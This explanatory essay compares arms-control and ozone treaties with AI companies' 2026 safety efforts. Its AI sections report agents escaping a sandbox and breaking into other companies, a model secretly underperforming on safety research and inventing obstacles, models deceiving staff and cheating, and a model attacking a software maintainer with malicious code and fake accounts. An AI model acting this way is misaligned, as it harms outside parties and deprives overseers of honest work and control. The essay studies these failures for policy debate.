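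### A moral ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, is close to a pure test of a shared moral rule. Its preamble calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and the treaty bans developing or possessing them, but it created no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

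The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians, but soon after signing it greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When American officials asked about a suspicious outbreak of disease in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described his work. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

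Pasechnik's decision shows that one person acting on conscience can expose a violation that a treaty provides no way to detect, but it came 17 years after the signing, and thousands of his colleagues had kept the secret. Many of them believed that the Americans were cheating too, the same fear that drives a security dilemma. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leading managers, later said that he had believed this until he toured former American facilities in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. Earlier visits might have removed one excuse for the violation.

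Most governments seem to have kept the ban on biological weapons. It is hard to say how much of this is due to conscience, because many generals doubted that the weapons would be useful in battle. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 partly for that reason.

The treaty banning chemical weapons came into force in 1997 with its own inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. But inspection doesn't guarantee disarmament, since Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and kept part of its arsenal hidden. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical stockpiles, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. In 2001 the United States gave this as one reason for rejecting a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty.

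### Saving the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues suggests that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

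Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and repeatedly tightened the limits until they had banned almost all of it. Every country has joined. The treaty's scientific advisers expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol worked without requiring people to give up refrigerators or become less selfish. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, and firms that had them stood to gain from a ban. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. In 1990 the richer countries also set up a fund to help pay for poorer countries to switch. China and India, which had held back, both joined within two years.

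The United States, which pushed hardest for the agreement, also stood to gain far more than it would spend. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The economist Scott Barrett drew attention to these figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Cutting CFCs was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Few other global dangers are so easy to address. Only a small number of companies made CFCs, and most people could keep using the same products.

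Cheating was also easier to detect than with germ weapons, because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Moral concern still played a part in the treaty's adoption, mostly at the beginning. In the mid-1970s many Americans stopped buying spray cans before any law required it, although one shopper's choice made no measurable difference to the ozone layer. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway then banned most CFC sprays without waiting for the rest of the world, which gave companies an early reason to look for substitutes. The governments that met in Montreal also acted before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, and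 Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed this foresight in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). But people who feared skin cancer were not necessarily acting out of compassion, and DuPont, the largest producer, opposed strict controls until 1986. A concerned minority started the process, and self-interest was enough to bring in the rest once the rules had changed what was profitable.

### A record with no control group

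A single case can refute a sweeping claim. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a solemn moral agreement is not enough, and the ozone treaty shows that a global danger can fall without a general moral awakening. But these cases don't show how much safety conscience or inspection adds on average. Nobody can rerun the 1962 crisis with a different officer on the submarine, for example. Comparing the biological and chemical weapons treaties gives only loose evidence about inspection, because the treaties also differ in their dates and the weapons they cover.

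Historians also favor cases that make a good story. A person who stops a false alarm becomes a hero, but hardly anyone remembers the alarms that a second radar corrected. This makes character look more important than it may have been. There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians have nothing to write about when an officer never gives a reckless order.

The historical record is biased because only survivors can study it. Humanity had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026 if the yearly risk of extinction was 1 percent, and a 92 percent chance if it was 0.1 percent. A visitor from another planet who had thought the two risks equally likely, and then found humanity alive, could raise the probability of the lower one from 50 to about 68 percent. People on Earth are in a different position because they could not have found themselves extinct. In a 2010 paper, Ćirković, Anders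 Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate such risks. Philosophers disagree about how large the correction should be. The effect is probably only partial for nuclear war, since most such wars would leave survivors to record them.

Near misses are more informative than survival alone, but they are too few to be reassuring. If there had been 20 serious alarms and none had led to war, the chance of war from each could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The true number of alarms is also unknown. The officers of B-59's brigade left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962, and the public first heard of it in 1995.

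## AI companies and the character of their systems

AI companies have disclosed some of their own failures within weeks or months, whereas the public waited decades to hear about the torpedo on B-59. The companies' leaders argue openly about how fast to go, and many of the people building these systems say they fear them. Studying their conduct is therefore a rare chance to see, while a dangerous technology is still new, how far moral concern protects a society from it.

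### Doubts about maturity, remedies in law and engineering

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems had the maturity to wield it. He then discussed five dangers and proposed remedies for each:

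| Danger | Main remedies in the essay |
|---|---|
| AI systems that turn against people | Training in good character, research into how models work inside, monitoring, laws requiring companies to disclose risks |
| Attacks by individuals, above all with germs | Filters on dangerous answers, screening of orders for synthetic genes, faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air |
| Governments or companies seizing power | No advanced chips for China's government, AI for the defence of democracies, legal limits on surveillance, an international taboo |
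| Unemployment and concentrated wealth | Better data, redeployment of staff, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Unforeseen effects of rapid progress | Help from trustworthy AI in anticipating them |

Most of these remedies are safeguards, though a few depend on character. A taboo requires people to feel revulsion, and philanthropy requires rich people to be willing to give. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

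Amodei also explained why he doesn't rely on companies' goodwill. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, and for some models these filters make up close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving the filters out, and Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma that no company could solve alone. He also listed AI companies among those who might abuse AI.

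Yet he ended by writing that survival would depend on humanity's character, determination, spirit and soul. This fits the rest of the essay if people need character to get the remedies adopted. He asked those closest to the technology to tell the truth about it, and others to stand on principle even against their own economic interests. Einstein and King gave moral growth much the same role.

### Competitors who agree that they are going too fast

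In January Amodei said that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He had concluded that disclosure laws were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models.

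On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a sealed test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had not asked them to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the incident "viscerally", and the company paused training.

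A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the July break-ins showed what a more capable group of agents might do. His response to this new evidence about the machines was a kind of foresight, but it came only after a near miss. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

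On 29 September, Amodei, Musk and four other executives signed an accord at the White House. It calls for each company to have internal controls, staff who check those controls, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the accord relies on a moral promise, but unlike the convention it calls for outside checks.

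The companies have slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no security incident forced the delay, in remarks quoted in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

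But both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, as the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports. In November Anthropic released two such models and sold shares to the public for the first time, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

### Why frightened people keep building

The fear expressed within AI companies can't be only a sales pitch, because some employees have given up their jobs over it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that sceptics have sometimes dismissed such warnings as a way to advertise how powerful the products are. But two Anthropic employees left and publicly criticised the industry's conduct shortly before Amodei's September essay. One of them, Joe Benton, described colleagues who felt trapped in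 a race. They feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him). Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project also left the work to those who stayed.

Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how much competition limits good intentions. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The company might have started with a short trial anyway, but a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, as the race models predict, whereas a law would make them all wait.

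Amodei calls his answer to the race a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, employees' values can put commercial pressure on employers who don't share them. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

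The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's answer would help show what kind of game the companies are playing. If they would all prefer a joint stop, they resemble Jervis's two countries, and enough reassurance would let them stop.

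Amodei's stated reasons suggest he would not want a full pause even then. He rejects one partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A more compassionate person might give such deaths even more weight and want to build faster. Competition therefore only partly explains why worried developers keep building AI. Some also judge the risk worth taking, and critics who call that judgement selfish still need to show that it is mistaken.

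### Who would gain from slower progress

The waiting period is one of five principles in Amodei's plan for legislation. Companies would also have to assess risks before training or using a powerful model internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access. Authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping its own regulation to its advantage.

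The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* develops the charge by arguing that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, so start-ups would suffer. The detailed framework that Anthropic published in June weakens this objection because it covers only developers who train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's November plan would also leave companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the safety rules, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to request.

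The charge still deserves attention, because Anthropic could support a legal slowdown out of either good intentions or self-interest. A slowdown would let it be careful without losing ground to American rivals. Nobody can tell from the proposal which motive matters more, but a legislature can judge whether the rules would work without knowing that. In one of the race models, fewer competitors means lower risk, so even a cartel might be safer than a crowded race. But a cartel would also concentrate power, which worries both Leo XIV and Acemoglu.

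Other critics find the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. thezvi doubts that risk reports will achieve much unless someone can penalise bad ones. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as the real one. If so, a company known for its concern about safety has treated a legal safeguard partly as a formality.

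### Teaching a machine good character

Some developers have tried to give their systems the qualities that moralists want in people. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of values that it calls a constitution. Amodei explains that the version published in January 2026 mostly gives principles and the reasons for them, because no list of rules could cover everything that millions of users ask about. The constitution encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful kind of person. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make biological weapons. Leo XIV would ask of any such document why a single company should decide what it says.

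The constitution also tells Claude, for now, to give human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgement. Claude may object to an instruction and openly refuse it, but it should not lie, secretly hold back effort or evade monitoring. Anthropic's reason is that training is unreliable and could leave a model with subtly bad values that the model itself can't detect, in which case people would need to be able to correct it. If oversight failed, good values would still give some protection, which a system trained only to obey would lack if it stopped obeying.

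Two protections are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. But the same training is meant to produce both Claude's values and its acceptance of oversight, so a single mistake could spoil both, and they could fail together as often as one time in ten. Amodei therefore also wants researchers to examine the computations inside a model for signs of deception, which doesn't require trusting the model's statements.

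Anthropic's experiments show why its developers don't rely on moral conviction alone. In one, they gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived the company's employees and worked against them, apparently on the principle that one should undermine evil people. The principle is defensible, but Claude applied it because of a false belief. Aum's followers also acted on sincere beliefs about what was good for other people.

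In another experiment, developers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but gave it tasks on which cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei explains this by saying that the model had come to treat itself as a bad person. The developers solved the problem by giving it permission to cheat, so that cheating no longer conflicted with being good. If he is right, character training can spread both good and bad behaviour from one situation to another.

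### Moral judgement without reliable conduct

In two findings from the autumn of 2026, models seemed able to recognise a moral problem but did not deal with it well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

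The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of these doubts may have been reasonable, since the tasks included teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many cases. The concealment is the more serious problem. If a model quietly does a poor job of testing a safety method, researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. Its researchers didn't find the exact cause, so the doubts may not have caused the poor work.

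A human researcher with similar doubts might also deliberately work slowly, but colleagues could ask why, and a replacement would probably have different scruples. Another copy of the same model would have the same tendencies, so a majority vote among 20 copies would offer much less protection than a vote among the 20 independent governments in the geoengineering example.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, described the second case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

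When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it did not attack any less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance of right and wrong therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, and a written ethics exam would have given false reassurance.

The ethics professors who condemned eating meat more often than other philosophers, but ate it about as often, show a similar gap between judgement and conduct. The resemblance is limited, because a professor remembers both condemning meat and eating it, and may feel ashamed of the inconsistency, while a model in a new session usually has no memory of what it did in an earlier one. People who act against their principles are also often giving in to an appetite or a habit, and nobody has shown that a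 model has anything equivalent. Its training may simply have rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than avoiding harm.

A model's character is also easier to test and change than a person's, because researchers can repeat a scenario with the same model as often as they like, and developers can retrain it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario. Their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may disappear in real situations. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it no longer treated a situation as a test, its behaviour got worse.

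### Outside evaluators inside the companies

If neither a developer's concern nor a model's stated values reliably predict conduct, outsiders need to be able to check that conduct themselves. Amodei's September plan would give evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they wouldn't depend entirely on tests that a model might recognise.

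Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company gave such access in October to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. thezvi welcomed these commitments but says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

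Evaluators could also reduce the companies' fear of one another. If the same kind of evaluator worked in every leading company, each company could find out whether the others were keeping a promise to slow down. Companies would then need less faith in their rivals' character, just as inspection lets a country disarm with less certainty about its rivals. This would work only among companies that let evaluators in, and Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate and harder step.

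The comparison with banking is imperfect because bank examiners answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR's staff can report a danger but can't order anyone to stop. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that anyone has softened a report, but the arrangement still depends on evaluators having enough integrity to displease a company that pays them or employs people close to them.

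Amodei wants a law to make evaluators compulsory. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei warned the public not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, but that AI was not among the three most important issues in the November election.

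Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in January, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them. Until a law passes, companies can change the evaluators' terms or end the arrangement.
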